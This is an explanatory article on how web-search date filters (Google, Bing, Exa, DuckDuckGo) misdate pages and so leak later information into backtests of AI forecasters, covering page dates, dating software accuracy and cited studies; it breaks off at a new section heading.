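# Why date filters in web search return later material, and what this does to tests of AI forecasters

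## Why do backtests of AI forecasters need a date filter?

A date filter is a search setting that keeps or drops a web page according to the date the search service has stored for it. Later material can get past the filter. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) limited a search to January to September 2024, and one result mentioned the Nobel Peace Prize of October 2024. Such slips are serious for researchers who test AI forecasters on past events, because they often rely on the filter to hide the outcomes.

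An AI forecaster is a program that uses a large language model (LLM) to put probabilities on future events, usually after searching the web. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early one in detail. The system is given a question, such as whether SpaceX's Starship rocket would lift off before 1 May 2023, and the rules for settling it. A language model writes queries for news search services, some about the whole question and some about parts of it (for an election, campaign finances or the state of the economy). A model then rates the relevance of each article found from its title and first 250 words, discards the less relevant ones and summarises the rest. Language models reason over the summaries and produce several probabilities, which the system combines into one.

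These systems have improved a great deal since then. On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, which humans also enter, for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

### Testing on questions with known answers

The cleanest test of a forecaster is to ask about events that have not happened yet and wait for the outcomes. The wait can last months or years, as El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, and a developer who has just changed a prompt wants to know today whether the change helped. Researchers therefore run backtests, in which the forecaster answers questions whose outcomes are already known, using only information from before a chosen cutoff date.

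Backtesting comes from fields such as finance, where analysts run a trading rule on old prices. Nobody backtests a human trader, because a person cannot forget what has already happened. *Backtesting with LLMs*, by FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, gives the result of the Brexit vote as an example. A program can start afresh on every run, so its developers can test it on the same questions as often as they like.

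Halawi and colleagues simulated forecasting in the past by giving each question up to five "retrieval dates" and searching only for articles from before each one. The dates are spaced further and further apart. If a question is open for D days, the k-th retrieval date falls (D − 1)^(k/5) days after it opens, so a 70-day question, about the average in their data, gets dates near days 2, 5, 13, 30 and 69. They measured D to the official closing date, even though many questions settle earlier. Measuring to the day of settlement would have leaked information about some answers. A question of the form "will this happen by December?" settles early only if the thing happens, so a forecaster could have inferred the answer from the retrieval dates.

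A backtest is valid only if the forecaster sees no information from after the cutoff. Any such information that reaches it is a leak, and FutureSearch holds that even a slight hint spoils the test. If a forecaster finds the outcome on a web page, its score no longer measures how well it reasons under uncertainty.

Answers can leak through the choice of questions as well as through search. Paleka and colleagues give the example of asking in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A forecaster that knows it is taking the test in 2025 can work out that the answer must be no, because she would have turned 100 in 2026 and the question could not yet have resolved "yes". A model's training data may also contain the outcome. *WorldReasoner* (2026), a forecasting benchmark, handles this by excluding questions that opened before the model's training cutoff.

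The date filter is meant to stop answers from leaking in through search. A backtest normally searches today's web, where a query about the Starship launch brings up reports of the launch. Researchers could in principle search without a filter and remove the leaks afterwards. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) uses an LLM to check the results for leaks, but still applies a date filter first. The researchers explain that without the filter, they would have to retrieve many more results and discard most of them.

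### The Brier score

Forecasting studies usually report a Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, averaged over all questions. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to an event that happens, and 30% and 60% to two that do not. The squared differences between the forecasts and the outcomes are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.36, which average about 0.163. Someone who answers 50% every time always scores 0.25, so 0.25 is the usual mark for no skill.

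The score rewards forecasters for reporting the probability they believe. If an event's true probability is p and the forecaster reports f, the expected score is (f − p)² + p(1 − p). The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is smallest when f equals p.

If a leaked page reveals the third outcome and the forecaster reports 2% instead of 60%, the average drops from 0.163 to about 0.043, with no change in the forecaster's skill. A single leak matters far less in a real test, which has many more than three questions, but the differences that researchers care about are also small. *Reasoning and Tools for Human-Level Forecasting* (Hsieh, Fu and Chen, 2024) reported 0.169 for its system and 0.172 for the human crowd on 201 questions. Going from 50% to near-certainty on the right answer lowers the score on one question by about 0.25, so three such leaks would lower the average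 by almost 0.004, more than the gap between the system and the crowd. This doesn't show that leaks produced the paper's result.

### Five dates for one page

A web page has more than one date. Five matter here, and an imaginary page shows how they can differ.

A web page's publication date is the day it first became public, and its information date is the date of the latest event or fact that its text reflects. For example, a local newspaper puts an article about bridge repairs online on 3 March 2025. The newest fact in the article is a council statement of 28 February that the work is behind schedule. The publication date is therefore 3 March, and the information date is 28 February.

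A search service's crawler, the software that finds and fetches pages, first comes across the article on 6 March, which is the first crawl date. The service finds "3 March" in the page's code and stores it as the assigned date. This is the date the service will compare with any filter, wherever it came from.

The bridge reopens on 20 June. The next day an editor adds a paragraph about the reopening at the top of the old article, under the same web address. The modification date becomes 21 June and the information date becomes 20 June, but the publication date is still 3 March. On 2 July, the latest crawl date, the crawler fetches the page again and the service stores the new text without changing the assigned date.

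In September a researcher backtests a forecaster on the question "Will the bridge reopen before 1 July 2025?", with a cutoff of 1 April. The filter keeps a page because its publication date, correctly recorded as 3 March, is before the cutoff. But the page now includes text added later, and the forecaster reads there that the bridge reopened on 20 June.

A different choice of assigned date would not have rescued the test:

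| If the service had assigned the | Day | The filter would | The forecaster would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication date | 3 March | keep the page | the June text, with the answer |
| First crawl date | 6 March | keep the page | the June text, with the answer |
| Modification date | 21 June | drop the page | nothing |
| Latest crawl date | 2 July | drop the page | nothing |

The forecaster should have seen the March text, which was fair evidence on 1 April, but no row of the table supplies it. A date filter can only select from the current versions of pages. Recovering an earlier version requires a snapshot, a stored copy of the page as it was on a known day.

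A page's crawl date sets an upper bound on when it was published. Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, use the time at which a web archive captured a page in this way. A capture from before the cutoff proves that the page already existed, but a later capture doesn't show when the page first appeared. They tried to date the web sources of 5,565 answers in a fact-checking dataset. For 40.5% of the answers they had only an archive time, and for another 19.4% they had no usable date.

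The information date is harder to determine because a page does not normally carry a label for it, so a person or a model has to read the text. Information that was once secret should be dated from when it became public. If an inspector finished a report on the bridge in March and the council released it in May, a forecaster with an April cutoff should not see the findings. El Lahib and colleagues follow this rule in their audit of search results, treating secrets disclosed after the cutoff as information from after the cutoff.

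A date filter checks that a page's assigned date is no later than the cutoff, but a backtest needs the page's information date to be no later than the cutoff. If the assigned date is correct and nobody has changed the page since publication, passing the filter is good evidence that the page meets the backtest's requirement. For other pages, it may be very weak evidence.

Tao, Li and Fan (2026) make the same point formally in *ForecastGym*. The evidence for a forecast with cutoff t should be a subset of what the web contained up to t. A date-filtered search run on a later day T instead takes results from the web as it stands at T and keeps each document d for which date(d) ≤ t. They note that this wrongly keeps a game preview that an editor later rewrites with the final score, and wrongly drops an undated page even if anyone could have read it at the time.

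### Which studies relied on date filters

Three studies from 2024 based prominent claims about AI forecasters on backtests like these. Their models are now old, so the results no longer indicate what AI can do, but the studies show how normal the practice was.

Halawi and colleagues asked news search services for articles published between a question's opening and the retrieval date, and relied on the dates those services reported. On 914 test questions, their system scored 0.179 and the human crowd scored 0.149. Hsieh and colleagues used Google and limited its search range to before 15 April 2024, the day they collected their questions. *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* (Phan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) tested a bot on 177 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and reported 87.7% accuracy, compared with 87.0% for the crowd. The bot could use only news and opinion articles from before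 a certain date.

How they enforced that limit was soon disputed. A commenter on *AI forecasting bots incoming*, a LessWrong forum post about the bot, quoted the technical report as relying on "the search engine's date cutoff feature". The commenter then searched Google for one of the test's own topics, an Israeli attack on Iran, with a cutoff of 1 October 2023. The first result was a real example of the problem with the imaginary bridge article. Google dated it 11 August 2022, but its text included updates from 19 April 2024. The commenter later added that the bot's code did at least check pages for tags giving the date of the last update, though these tags were probably not reliable.

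One bad search result does not refute a study. Paleka and colleagues criticise this whole way of testing, but they concede that they have no proof that the flaws inflated anyone's published scores, and object that a reader cannot tell whether this happened. El Lahib and colleagues later ran an audit and found major leaks for most of the questions they checked. They name all three studies as examples of backtests that depended on date filters or reported timestamps.

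Researchers also limit searches by date outside forecasting. *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) and *DEFAME* (Braun, Rothermel and colleagues, 2024) limited searches for fact-checking evidence to documents from before the claim. *Unfolding the Headline* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a date setting in Bing's search API, a search service for programs, to build news timelines. *AVeriTeC* describes its guarantee against leaks as approximate, partly because Google's search API does not always infer an article's publication date correctly.

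## How does a search engine work out when a page was published?

Web pages don't have to carry a publication date, and nobody checks the dates that publishers supply. A search engine therefore has to infer the date from whatever clues it can find. SalahEldeen and Nelson (2013), in *Carbon Dating The Web*, point out that most pages have no creation date. When a page does have one, its precision can range from the month and year on a forum post to the exact second on a news site.

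Publishers or their site software supply some of the clues, and these dates can be too early or too late. Outsiders record other clues, such as the day a crawler first fetched the page, which show only the latest date the page could have been published. In a backtest, a date that is too late makes the filter drop a page that the forecaster could have had, while a date that is too early may let through a page from after the cutoff. El Lahib and colleagues list unreliable metadata as one of the four main ways later information gets into date-filtered results.

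### Dates that publishers supply

The most familiar clue is the visible date near the headline. An author or the site's content management system (the software that stores and publishes its articles) adds it, and it may be the date of publication or of the last update. Software can easily misread such dates. For example, "03/04/2025" means 3 April in Britain and 4 March in the United States. A time without a time zone could be local to the web server, local to the crawler, or Greenwich Mean Time, and the difference can move the date by a day. Software may also pick up the wrong date, such as that of a related story in the sidebar or an event the article announces.

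Structured data avoids some of this confusion. It is a block of labelled facts in the page's code, meant for machines, and usually follows the shared vocabulary of schema.org. The field `datePublished` gives the publication date and `dateModified` the date of the last change. An example in Google's current guidance to publishers reads "2021-07-20T08:00:00+08:00", which means 8 a.m. on 20 July 2021 in a time zone eight hours ahead of universal time. That is midnight in universal time, so an article published an hour earlier would be dated 20 July locally but 19 July in universal time. The accuracy of these fields still depends on the publisher. Search Engine Land's *The truth about byline dates in SEO* describes sites whose structured data and visible dates conflict, and others that change dates to make old content look fresh.

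Meta tags are short labels at the top of a page's code. One of them, `article:published_time`, serves the same purpose as `datePublished`, and Lu and Setiawan trusted the two equally when they tried to date the sources in their fact-checking data. They gave less weight to generic date tags, which may not specify what the date refers to. Content management systems write these labels differently, so a program that dates pages has to recognise many versions.

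Some sites put the date in the page's address, as in /2020/10/30/. Changing an address breaks existing links, so this date tends to survive later edits. Lu and Setiawan rank it as their most reliable signal. Barbaresi (2020), in *htmldate*, the paper behind a popular program for dating web pages, considers the address unreliable. Both can be right, since these dates may be accurate but missing from most pages. Lu and Setiawan found one for only 9.6% of their answers.

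A sitemap is a file in which a site lists its pages for crawlers. Its `lastmod` field is meant to give the day a page last changed, rather than the day it was published. The field can also be wrong for many pages at once, because a site that rebuilds all its pages overnight may give them all the same new date. Some sitemaps also include publication times, and SalahEldeen and Nelson used sitemaps to get the true dates of the Google News and Yahoo News pages in their tests.

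Web servers can also send a date, in the Last-Modified header that accompanies a page. SalahEldeen and Nelson warn that many servers deliberately give a recent date so that crawlers keep coming back. In one of their examples, a blog post has February 2012 in its address and 27 February 2013 in its header. The header is also often missing, and they obtained a date from it for only 134 of 1,200 pages.

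### Traces that others record

A search service that crawls the web continually can record the day it first found a page. *iCrawl* (2016), a paper on collecting fresh web pages for journalists and researchers, calls this the "inception date" and notes that many large search engines and web archives use it to estimate a page's age. The delay between publication and this date depends on the page and the crawler. GDELT, a database that monitors news around the world, processed articles a median of 129 minutes after their stated publication time, according to *ReGKG-2025* (Klimin, 2026), which tried to fill a gap in the database after an outage. A crawler may take far longer to find a page that few others link to. A search company that began crawling in 2024 has no first crawl dates before 2024, even for older pages.

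The first crawl date also applies to the address rather than the text, so it will be too early if a site puts a new article at an old address.

Older search engines could date a page by the last update their crawler had picked up, rather than by the page's first appearance. *Multiple Presents* (Hellsten, Leydesdorff and Wouters, 2009), which used searches on AltaVista and Google, describes date stamps of this kind.

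Public web archives record when they captured a page, and anyone can look this up. In Klimin's collection of 281,620 news articles, the median delay between publication and capture was 5.7 hours for the Wayback Machine and 1.2 hours for Common Crawl, counting only articles with a publication time precise to the minute. These medians cover only articles that the archives captured, and many pages are never archived. SalahEldeen and Nelson cite earlier estimates that between 16% and 79% of pages have an archived copy, depending on where the sample comes from. They add that some archives wait 6 to 12 months before releasing their copies.

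Links also help date a page, because it must be at least as old as the first link to it from social media or another website. To find when a link first appeared on another page, SalahEldeen and Nelson search through the archived copies of that page. They check the middle copy for the link, keep the half of the copies in which it must have first appeared, and repeat. Fewer than 15 steps were enough for CNN.com, which had more than 23,000 copies. The method assumes that a link stays once added, which is doubtful for the front page of a news site.

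### Google's guidance to publishers

Google works out when a page was published from several factors, including any prominent date on the page and the dates in its structured data (Google, 2019). It doesn't rely on any single factor because each can go wrong. For example, publishers may not show a clear date, and structured data may be missing or in the wrong time zone. Google's current guidance repeats this policy, but neither the guidance nor the 2019 post gives a full list of the factors or their weights.

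Google gives its best estimate of when a page was "published or significantly updated". This is awkward for anyone running a backtest, because the estimate may be the publication date for one page and the modification date for another, and a searcher who sees only the date cannot tell which.

Google asks publishers to show a clear date with a label such as "Published" or "Last updated", and to include a matching date in structured data. It tells them not to use future dates or the date of an event the page describes. If Google still picks the wrong date, it advises removing other dates from the page, such as those next to related stories. Search Engine Roundtable's *Wrong Dates In Google Search Results Does Not Imply Site Quality Issues* reports that Mueller sees a wrong date as a data problem, not a sign that the site is poor.

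Freshness can help a page rank in search, so publishers have a motive to make old pages look new. Google's news service allows publishers to give an article a new date and time if it has changed substantially. Google tells them not to "artificially freshen a story" without adding significant information or having some other compelling reason. They also may not publish a slightly altered copy of a story, delete the original and redirect readers to the copy. If a site fakes its dates, Google can stop showing dates beside its search results, as Google's Gary Illyes explained in a talk covered by Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Date Bylines In Search Results Snippets Penalty* (2017).

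Artificial freshening makes a page look too new, so a backtest loses some evidence, but this does not by itself leak answers. Leaving the old date on a page after a significant update is more harmful, because the new material can then pass a date filter. Google recommends changing the visible date after such an update, but a publisher may not do so.

### Date fields in Google's exposed documentation

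In 2024, leaked internal documentation gave outsiders a look at how Google stores dates. According to TechSpot, Google's automated software had put the documentation on GitHub, a code-sharing site, apparently by mistake. SparkToro's *An Anonymous Source Shared Thousands of Leaked Google Search API Documents* (2024) publicised the leak that May.

*Internal docs leak reveals Google myths and internal features*, an analysis by SE Ranking, which sells search-marketing tools, identifies three dates for each page. SE Ranking interprets the "byline date" as the one given explicitly on the page, the "syntactic date" as one taken from the address or title, and the "semantic date" as one taken from the content.

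The documentation only partly supports this. Google has separate fields for the byline date and the syntactic date, but its notes on them don't explain where the syntactic date comes from. They do specify that it is never later than the crawl date. One setting marks a byline date as high-confidence, and another marks a date as fit to display beside a search result. A third excludes the syntactic date from "date restricts", which presumably means date filters.

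If no single date is good enough, Google can store a range instead. It also has a separate field for the last significant update, and it keeps statistics on unreliable dates for each website and subject category. This suggests that Google's engineers consider some dates good enough for one purpose but not another, so the date a searcher sees may not be the one the filter uses. The documentation is only a list of fields with short notes, so it doesn't show how much weight each date gets or whether Google still uses them all.

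### How accurate is dating software?

SalahEldeen and Nelson built a program, Carbon Date, that gathers dated traces of a page and takes the earliest. It looks for the first tweet that links to the page, the first time someone shortened its address with Bitly, the first link from another site, the first archived copy, the Last-Modified header and a crawl date from Google's search API. They tested it on 1,200 pages with known dates, 100 from each of 12 sources that included news sites, blogs and YouTube. The program produced a date for 910 pages (75.9%) and got the exact day for 393 (32.8%). Google's crawl date was closest to the truth for 370 pages, the first tweet for 236 and links from other sites for only three. Topsy, which supplied the tweets, has since closed.

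Carbon Date's results for mementoweb.org show how far apart the signals can be. The earliest archived copy was from 30 September 2009, Google's date was 16 November 2009, the first Bitly link was from March 2011, and the server gave 20 April 2012 as the last change. Carbon Date chose the archive's date, the earliest of these. Taking the earliest date makes sense for traces, because none of them can predate the page, so the earliest is the closest. It is riskier with dates that publishers supply, because a single date that is too early overrides all the correct ones. SalahEldeen and Nelson guard against the most obvious errors by ignoring dates before 1995 in their archive search.

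Barbaresi's program, htmldate, needs only the page to estimate its date. It checks the meta tags first, then date markers in the rest of the code, and then dates in the text. In "fast" mode it accepts only precise patterns in the text, while in "extensive" mode it collects every possible date and picks the most probable. In Barbaresi's test on 225 pages, the extensive mode found the right date for 88.9%, and the best rival program did so for 57.8%.

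A newer test, from June 2026, uses 1,000 pages, mostly in German. htmldate's *Evaluation* gives the precision of each program (how many of the dates it returned were correct) and its recall, which falls when it returns no date. Together with the overall accuracy, these figures yield approximate counts of right, wrong and missing dates:

| Program | Right date | Wrong date | No date |
|---|---|---|---|
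| htmldate, extensive | 903 | 91 | 6 |
| htmldate, fast | 861 | 71 | 68 |
| newspaper4k | 680 | 66 | 254 |
| news-please | 680 | 125 | 195 |
| articleDateExtractor | 656 | 119 | 225 |
| goose3 | 545 | 41 | 414 |
| date_guesser | 544 | 110 | 346 |

In the table, goose3 is one of the two least accurate programs, but it also returns the fewest wrong dates. That could make it the better choice for a backtest that drops undated pages. Such a backtest loses some evidence when a date is missing, but a wrong date may leak the answer.

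The extensive mode of htmldate scored 86.5% in November 2023 and 90.3% in 2026, but the program may have improved very little. Its developers corrected some of the reference dates before the later test, and an unchanged version of articleDateExtractor gained 3.4 percentage points between the two tests, almost as much as htmldate's 3.8.

*From htmldate*, by the makers of the competing program turbohtml, reports 89% accuracy for htmldate and 85% for turbohtml on 200 news pages from htmldate's evaluation data. On 55 hand-picked difficult pages, htmldate scored 96% and turbohtml 69%, but those pages come from htmldate's own test suite, which favours htmldate.

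htmldate's developers test only on pages with a clearly identifiable date, so their figures overstate how well the programs would do on the web as a whole. Lu and Setiawan could date only about 40% of their answers from the page or its address, and did not check a sample of those dates by hand. Some dates go missing for technical reasons. The Wayback Machine serves some copies in compressed form, and a program that fails to unpack them gets garbled text, which looks just like a page without a date.

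A program that nearly always returns a date will sometimes guess. In an example from htmldate's documentation, extensive mode dates Creative Commons' "about" page to 11 August 2017, while the stricter search returns no date. When htmldate finds only a year, it can fill in 1 January, which makes a page from December look eleven months older than it is.

Archives can reveal some of these errors. In 8,062 of Klimin's records, or 2.9%, the archive captured the page before its stated publication time. Klimin suggests that the date may have been extracted wrongly or the page may have changed. But this check finds only dates that are too late. If an article from June is dated March, every capture comes after the stated date, so the check misses the error. Dates that are too early are the ones that can cause leaks in a backtest, and the 2.9% doesn't measure how common they are.

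### One article, three dates

The date a search engine gives a page can depend on its rule for choosing between signals. The newspaper put the imaginary article about bridge repairs online on 3 March 2025, and an editor added the news of the reopening on 21 June. Suppose also that the reporter started the draft on 24 February and the site's software put that date in the address. The page now carries three dates: 24 February in the address, 3 March in `datePublished`, and "Updated 21 June 2025" under the headline.

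| Rule | Assigned date |
|---|---|
| Take the earliest date | 24 February |
| Prefer the address, as Lu and Setiawan do | 24 February |
| Prefer `datePublished` | 3 March |
| Prefer the visible date | 21 June |
| Take the latest date | 21 June |
| Estimate when the page was "published or significantly updated", as Google does | 3 March or 21 June |

With a cutoff of 1 March, the rules that give 24 February as the date would let through an article that nobody outside the newspaper could read yet. The search service's own records would not reveal the mistake, because its crawler first fetched the page on 6 March. That rules out 21 June as the publication date but fits either of the other two dates.

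## What do the date filters of Google, Bing, Exa and similar services test?

Google, Bing and Exa would not all treat a page like the bridge article the same way, and none of their date filters tests the information date. Google uses an estimate of when the page was published or updated. Bing's search API used the day Bing discovered the page. Exa, which sells web search to AI developers, has one filter for the publication date and another for the crawl date.

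### Google's operators and time menu

Google users can limit a search by date in two main ways. They can choose a period, such as the past week or a custom range, from a menu under "Tools", or they can type `before:` or `after:` and a date into the search box. A custom range needs both a start and an end date, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Shares Insight About Time-Based Search Operators*, whereas `before:` needs only an end date.

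On its current help page, Google describes `before:` as a way to find documents "last updated before" a date. The Advanced Search form has a similar filter, "Last update", which Google says finds pages updated within the chosen time. If the operators did test the modification date, they would suit a backtest well, because they would exclude any page edited after the cutoff.

There are good reasons to doubt that the filter tests when a page was last edited. When Google launched the operators in April 2019, it said only that they return documents before and after a date. It also warned that some dates would be "incorrect or imprecise", as Search Engine Roundtable (2019) reported, partly because websites have no standard way to mark when they publish or republish a page. A LessWrong commenter using a 2023 cutoff also found an article with 2024 updates, which a filter that reliably tested the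 last edit would have excluded.

Google may not detect an edit to a page. In May 2025 its spokesman Danny Sullivan noted that some sites don't indicate when they have updated an older page. He also said the date operators were still in beta, six years after their launch, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google before* (2025).

Google is most confident in its dates for news, so at the launch Sullivan recommended the operators mainly for news searches. On the same day, Google removed the option to sort ordinary web results by date but kept it for news, where it considered the dates "meaningful and valid". An AI forecaster also reads company pages, statistics and reference works, where Google is less confident in its dates. Those dates are also harder to check by eye, because only the News tab always shows a date beside each result.

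Even a correct date can be off by a day for the person searching. When a user complained about results from outside the chosen period, Sullivan suggested that Google might be calculating the period in a different time zone from the user's. A one-day difference matters to a researcher whose question is settled the day after the cutoff.

Google's help pages do not cover how the operators handle pages without a date. Boolean Strings' *Google Introduces before*, a post on a site about search techniques, reports that such pages do not appear in date-restricted results.

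### The fault of summer 2026

In late July 2026 Google's time menu stopped working, and users who chose a period got pages from before and after it. Android Authority's *It's not just you* (2026) reproduced the fault with several accounts, devices and queries. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Filter By Recent Broken (Fixed)* (2026) reported that the fault also affected the News tab, although sorting news by date still worked.

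The typed operators reportedly kept working throughout. A Reddit user suggested that the fault was in the menu's JavaScript, which would explain the difference, but Google never confirmed this. Rajan Patel, Google's vice-president for search engineering, announced a fix on 2 August. Phonandroid's *Google corrige enfin ce bug qui rendait ses filtres de recherche inutilisables* (2026) reported that the fault lasted nearly a week. The menu was returning accurate results again when Android Authority's *Google Search patches bug that broke time filters* (2026) came out on 6 August, but Google had still not given a cause.

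Search Engine Roundtable's *Google To Fix Custom Date Range Google Search Bug* describes an earlier fault in the menu's custom date range. Then too, Sullivan advised people to type the operators instead.

These faults are separate from the problem of wrong dates. Even if Google had had the right date for every page, a backtest that used the menu that week would have run without a working filter. The search still returned results, so a program that did not check their dates could easily have missed the problem.

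### Google's programmable search

Google also offers Programmable Search Engine, which lets website owners and developers build search tools on Google's index. It has two date settings, but only one can set an upper limit on dates.

The simpler setting, `dateRestrict`, takes a number of days, weeks, months or years, so `d7` requests results from the past seven days. Google's *Method*, the reference page for one version of the search API, doesn't specify which of a page's dates the setting tests or how it treats undated pages. The setting is no use for a backtest because it always counts back from today. A researcher can request results from the past two years but can't request everything before 1 April 2025.

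The other setting sorts results by date or restricts them to a date range, which can have only an upper limit. Google's *Filtering and sorting search results* says that the date can be Google's own estimate, based on the page's address, title, byline date and "other features", or a date the site supplies in its code, such as a meta tag called `pubdate`. A strict sort leaves out pages that lack the chosen date. Google does not specify whether a range also leaves them out.

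Google's example on that page for "only dates before 2009" uses a range that ends in `20091231`, or 31 December 2009. The ranges include their end dates, so this one includes all of 2009. A researcher who copied the pattern for a backtest would set the cutoff a year too late.

Google is giving users of its Custom Search JSON API until 1 January 2027 to move to another service, according to its *Evolving Programmable Search Engine*. It suggests Vertex AI Search for searches of up to 50 sites, and asks anyone who needs to search the whole web to get in touch about another product. Vertex AI Search also relies on estimated dates. For basic website searches, it can sort results by "Google-inferred page dates", according to Google Cloud's *Order web search results*.

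### Bing's freshness parameter

The Bing search API that Wu and colleagues used for their news timelines had a date setting called `freshness`, which accepted "Day", "Week", "Month" or a range of dates. According to Microsoft's *Filter the answers that Bing returns*, the setting tested the date on which Bing originally discovered the page, "not when the publisher published the webpage". Microsoft's reference page, *Web Search API v7 query parameters*, also defines each option by when Bing "discovered" the page.

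Each result came with a field called `datePublished`, which also held the discovery date, despite its name. A developer who used it to check the filter would have been comparing the discovery date with itself.

The discovery date, like any first crawl date, doesn't depend on what the publisher claims, but the filter would still have kept the bridge article with its June text. Microsoft doesn't discuss undated pages, but there should be none, since Bing has to discover a page before indexing it.

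Bing could also add pages from outside the period, including pages from after the cutoff, if fewer pages matched than the user had requested. The default request was for ten pages, and a search about a minor event in a short period might well have found fewer. A developer could have removed the pages from after the cutoff by checking each result's discovery date.

Microsoft retired the API on 11 August 2025 (PPC Land, 2025). It recommended Grounding with Bing Search instead, which gives search results to an AI model that writes an answer. That service's freshness parameter still filters by date of discovery. But Microsoft advises new users to start with a simpler tool, Web Search, whose listed settings cover location and the amount of context but not dates.

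The replacement is a poor fit for many backtests even with the parameter. Microsoft's *Grounding with Bing* describes the service as an add-on to certain Microsoft products, with outputs that are "not directly accessible" to other programs. So researchers who used to collect Bing's results, check them and pass them to their own forecaster can't simply switch to it. In 2026 Microsoft also announced Web IQ, a set of search APIs for AI agents that uses Bing's index, according to Neowin's *Microsoft introduces Web IQ, a Bing-powered search system built for AI agents* (2026).

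### DuckDuckGo's date range

The search engine DuckDuckGo gets most of its ordinary web links from Bing, according to its help pages. Thurrott's *Microsoft is Retiring Bing Search APIs* (2025) cites reports that DuckDuckGo kept its access to Bing's results when Microsoft closed the API to others.

DuckDuckGo's help page about its date filter lists the past day, week and month, but doesn't specify which date the filter tests or what happens to undated pages. The company later added the past year, which it said had been difficult because it depends on several partners for its results and needed their help. Users could not choose their own dates at that point, but now they can, judging by Glines's *DuckDuckGo Date Range*, the page for a browser extension that saves the user's choice.

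DuckDuckGo gets most of its links from Bing, so its date filter may well test Bing's discovery dates. DuckDuckGo does not confirm this, and it could use different dates for results from other partners. A researcher who uses the filter in a backtest therefore can't tell which kind of dating error to expect.

### Exa's two filters

Exa lets developers filter by two dates. `startPublishedDate` and `endPublishedDate` apply to the publication date, while `startCrawlDate` and `endCrawlDate` apply to the date Exa discovered the link. A developer can set upper limits on both in the same search.

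Exa advertises its publication date filters as "strict" in *Which tool offers the most reliable publication date filtering for web searches?*, a promotional page last updated in December 2025. It contrasts them with older APIs that confuse crawl dates with publication dates, and promises that its software works out "the actual publication date".

Exa's technical specification, *Search*, makes a weaker claim. It defines `publishedDate` as "an estimate of the creation date, from parsing HTML content" and allows the field to be empty. An earlier specification, with examples from 2024, has the same definition. Exa's filter may well compare dates strictly, but the dates it compares are estimates and can be wrong.

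The sample results in the current specification show how far off an estimate can be. One sample, a paper about an AI system called HuggingGPT, has a `publishedDate` of 16 November 2023, but the text of the page gives 25 May 2023. Another, a survey of language models, has a `publishedDate` only 12 seconds later. Unrelated papers are unlikely to have come out 12 seconds apart, so these may be the times at which software processed the pages. Dates that are too late, like these, would not cause leaks.

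The samples in the earlier specification are more worrying for a backtest. They include the websites of five legal technology companies, and every date falls on the first of a month, three of them on 1 January 2023. A company's home page has no obvious publication date, and its text may change many times. With a cutoff in mid-2023, the filter would keep all five sites, even if text had been added to them after that date. These few samples can't show how often Exa's dates are wrong.

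Exa promises to return "only links with a published date before" the upper limit. Taken literally, this rules out pages with an empty date, but Exa does not say in its specification how the filter treats them. Exa's company and people searches do not support date filters, and a developer who tries to use one gets an error message instead of unfiltered results.

Exa's crawl date filter gives some protection against publication dates that are too early. If an article from June is dated March, Exa can't have discovered it before June unless the site reused an old address. An upper limit on the crawl date would therefore drop the article, along with many harmless pages that Exa found late.

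Neither filter controls which version of the text the developer receives. By default, Exa returns its stored copy of a page and fetches the live page if it has none. The `maxAgeHours` setting lets the developer require a more recent copy, and a value of 0 makes Exa always fetch the live page. This suits users who want current information, but a backtest needs a copy at least as old as the cutoff, which a maximum age cannot ensure. A value of −1 makes Exa use only stored copies, but it may have stored them after the cutoff.

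### The filters compared

The table gives the position as the companies document it. "Not stated" means that the company's description of the filter leaves the point open.

| Filter | Date it tests | Where the date comes from | Pages without a date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google `before:` and `after:` | "Last updated", but probably an estimate of publication or update | Several clues, including visible dates and structured data | Not stated; Boolean Strings reports that they drop out |
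| Google programmable search, `dateRestrict` | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Google programmable search, date range | Google's estimate, or a date the site supplies | Address, title, byline and other features, or the site's own code | Not stated for a range; a strict sort drops them |
| DuckDuckGo date filter | Not stated | Not stated; most links come from Bing | Not stated |
| Bing `freshness` (API retired in 2025) | Day Bing discovered the page | Bing's own records | Should not occur |
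| Exa published date | Estimated publication date | The page's HTML code | Not stated; the wording implies that they drop out |
| Exa crawl date | Day Exa discovered the link | Exa's own records | Should not occur |

### Why a filter for fresh news makes a poor upper limit

Search companies present these filters mainly as a way to find recent pages. Microsoft introduced `freshness` as a remedy for results more than 30 days old, and DuckDuckGo's example is a user who wants the latest reports about SpaceX. Exa promises that a search for last week's news will return articles written last week. A backtest needs an upper limit on the date, rather than the lower limit these users want.

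Dating errors do little harm to someone looking for fresh news. A reader who misses a new article because it was dated too early will probably find the same facts in another report, and an old story dated too late wastes only a moment of the reader's time.

Many reports of the same event help a news reader, who needs only one correctly dated article, but in a backtest each extra report is another chance for a leak. If 1% of the pages that pass a filter reveal the outcome, and a forecaster reads 20 pages for each question, the chance that at least one page reveals the outcome is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%, assuming the errors are independent. An error rate that a news reader would hardly notice could therefore spoil nearly a fifth of the questions in a backtest.

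News readers and researchers running backtests also want different versions of a page. Readers like an article to be updated with the latest developments, but in a backtest those updates leak later information. Bing also fills short lists of results with pages from outside the chosen period. Most people would rather see a slightly older article than an empty page, but a researcher running a backtest would rather get no results.

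A 2007 change to Google's date filter shows how a filter can improve for one purpose and get worse for the other. Until then, the filter had used the date Google last indexed a page, according to *Get Fresh Search Results from Google* (2007), a post on the unofficial blog Google Operating System. This was almost useless for finding new pages, because Google kept revisiting old ones and they all looked recent. Google switched to the date it first indexed the page. Cutts's *Useful Google feature* showed site owners how to use a filter of this kind to list the pages Google had newly found on their sites.

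The old rule would have been safer for a backtest. If Google last indexed a page before the cutoff, its stored copy can't include anything later, whereas a page first indexed before the cutoff may have been updated since. But the old rule would also have excluded almost every page that Google visited regularly, including most of the news a forecaster needs.

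## How does a wrong or missing date let a later page through?

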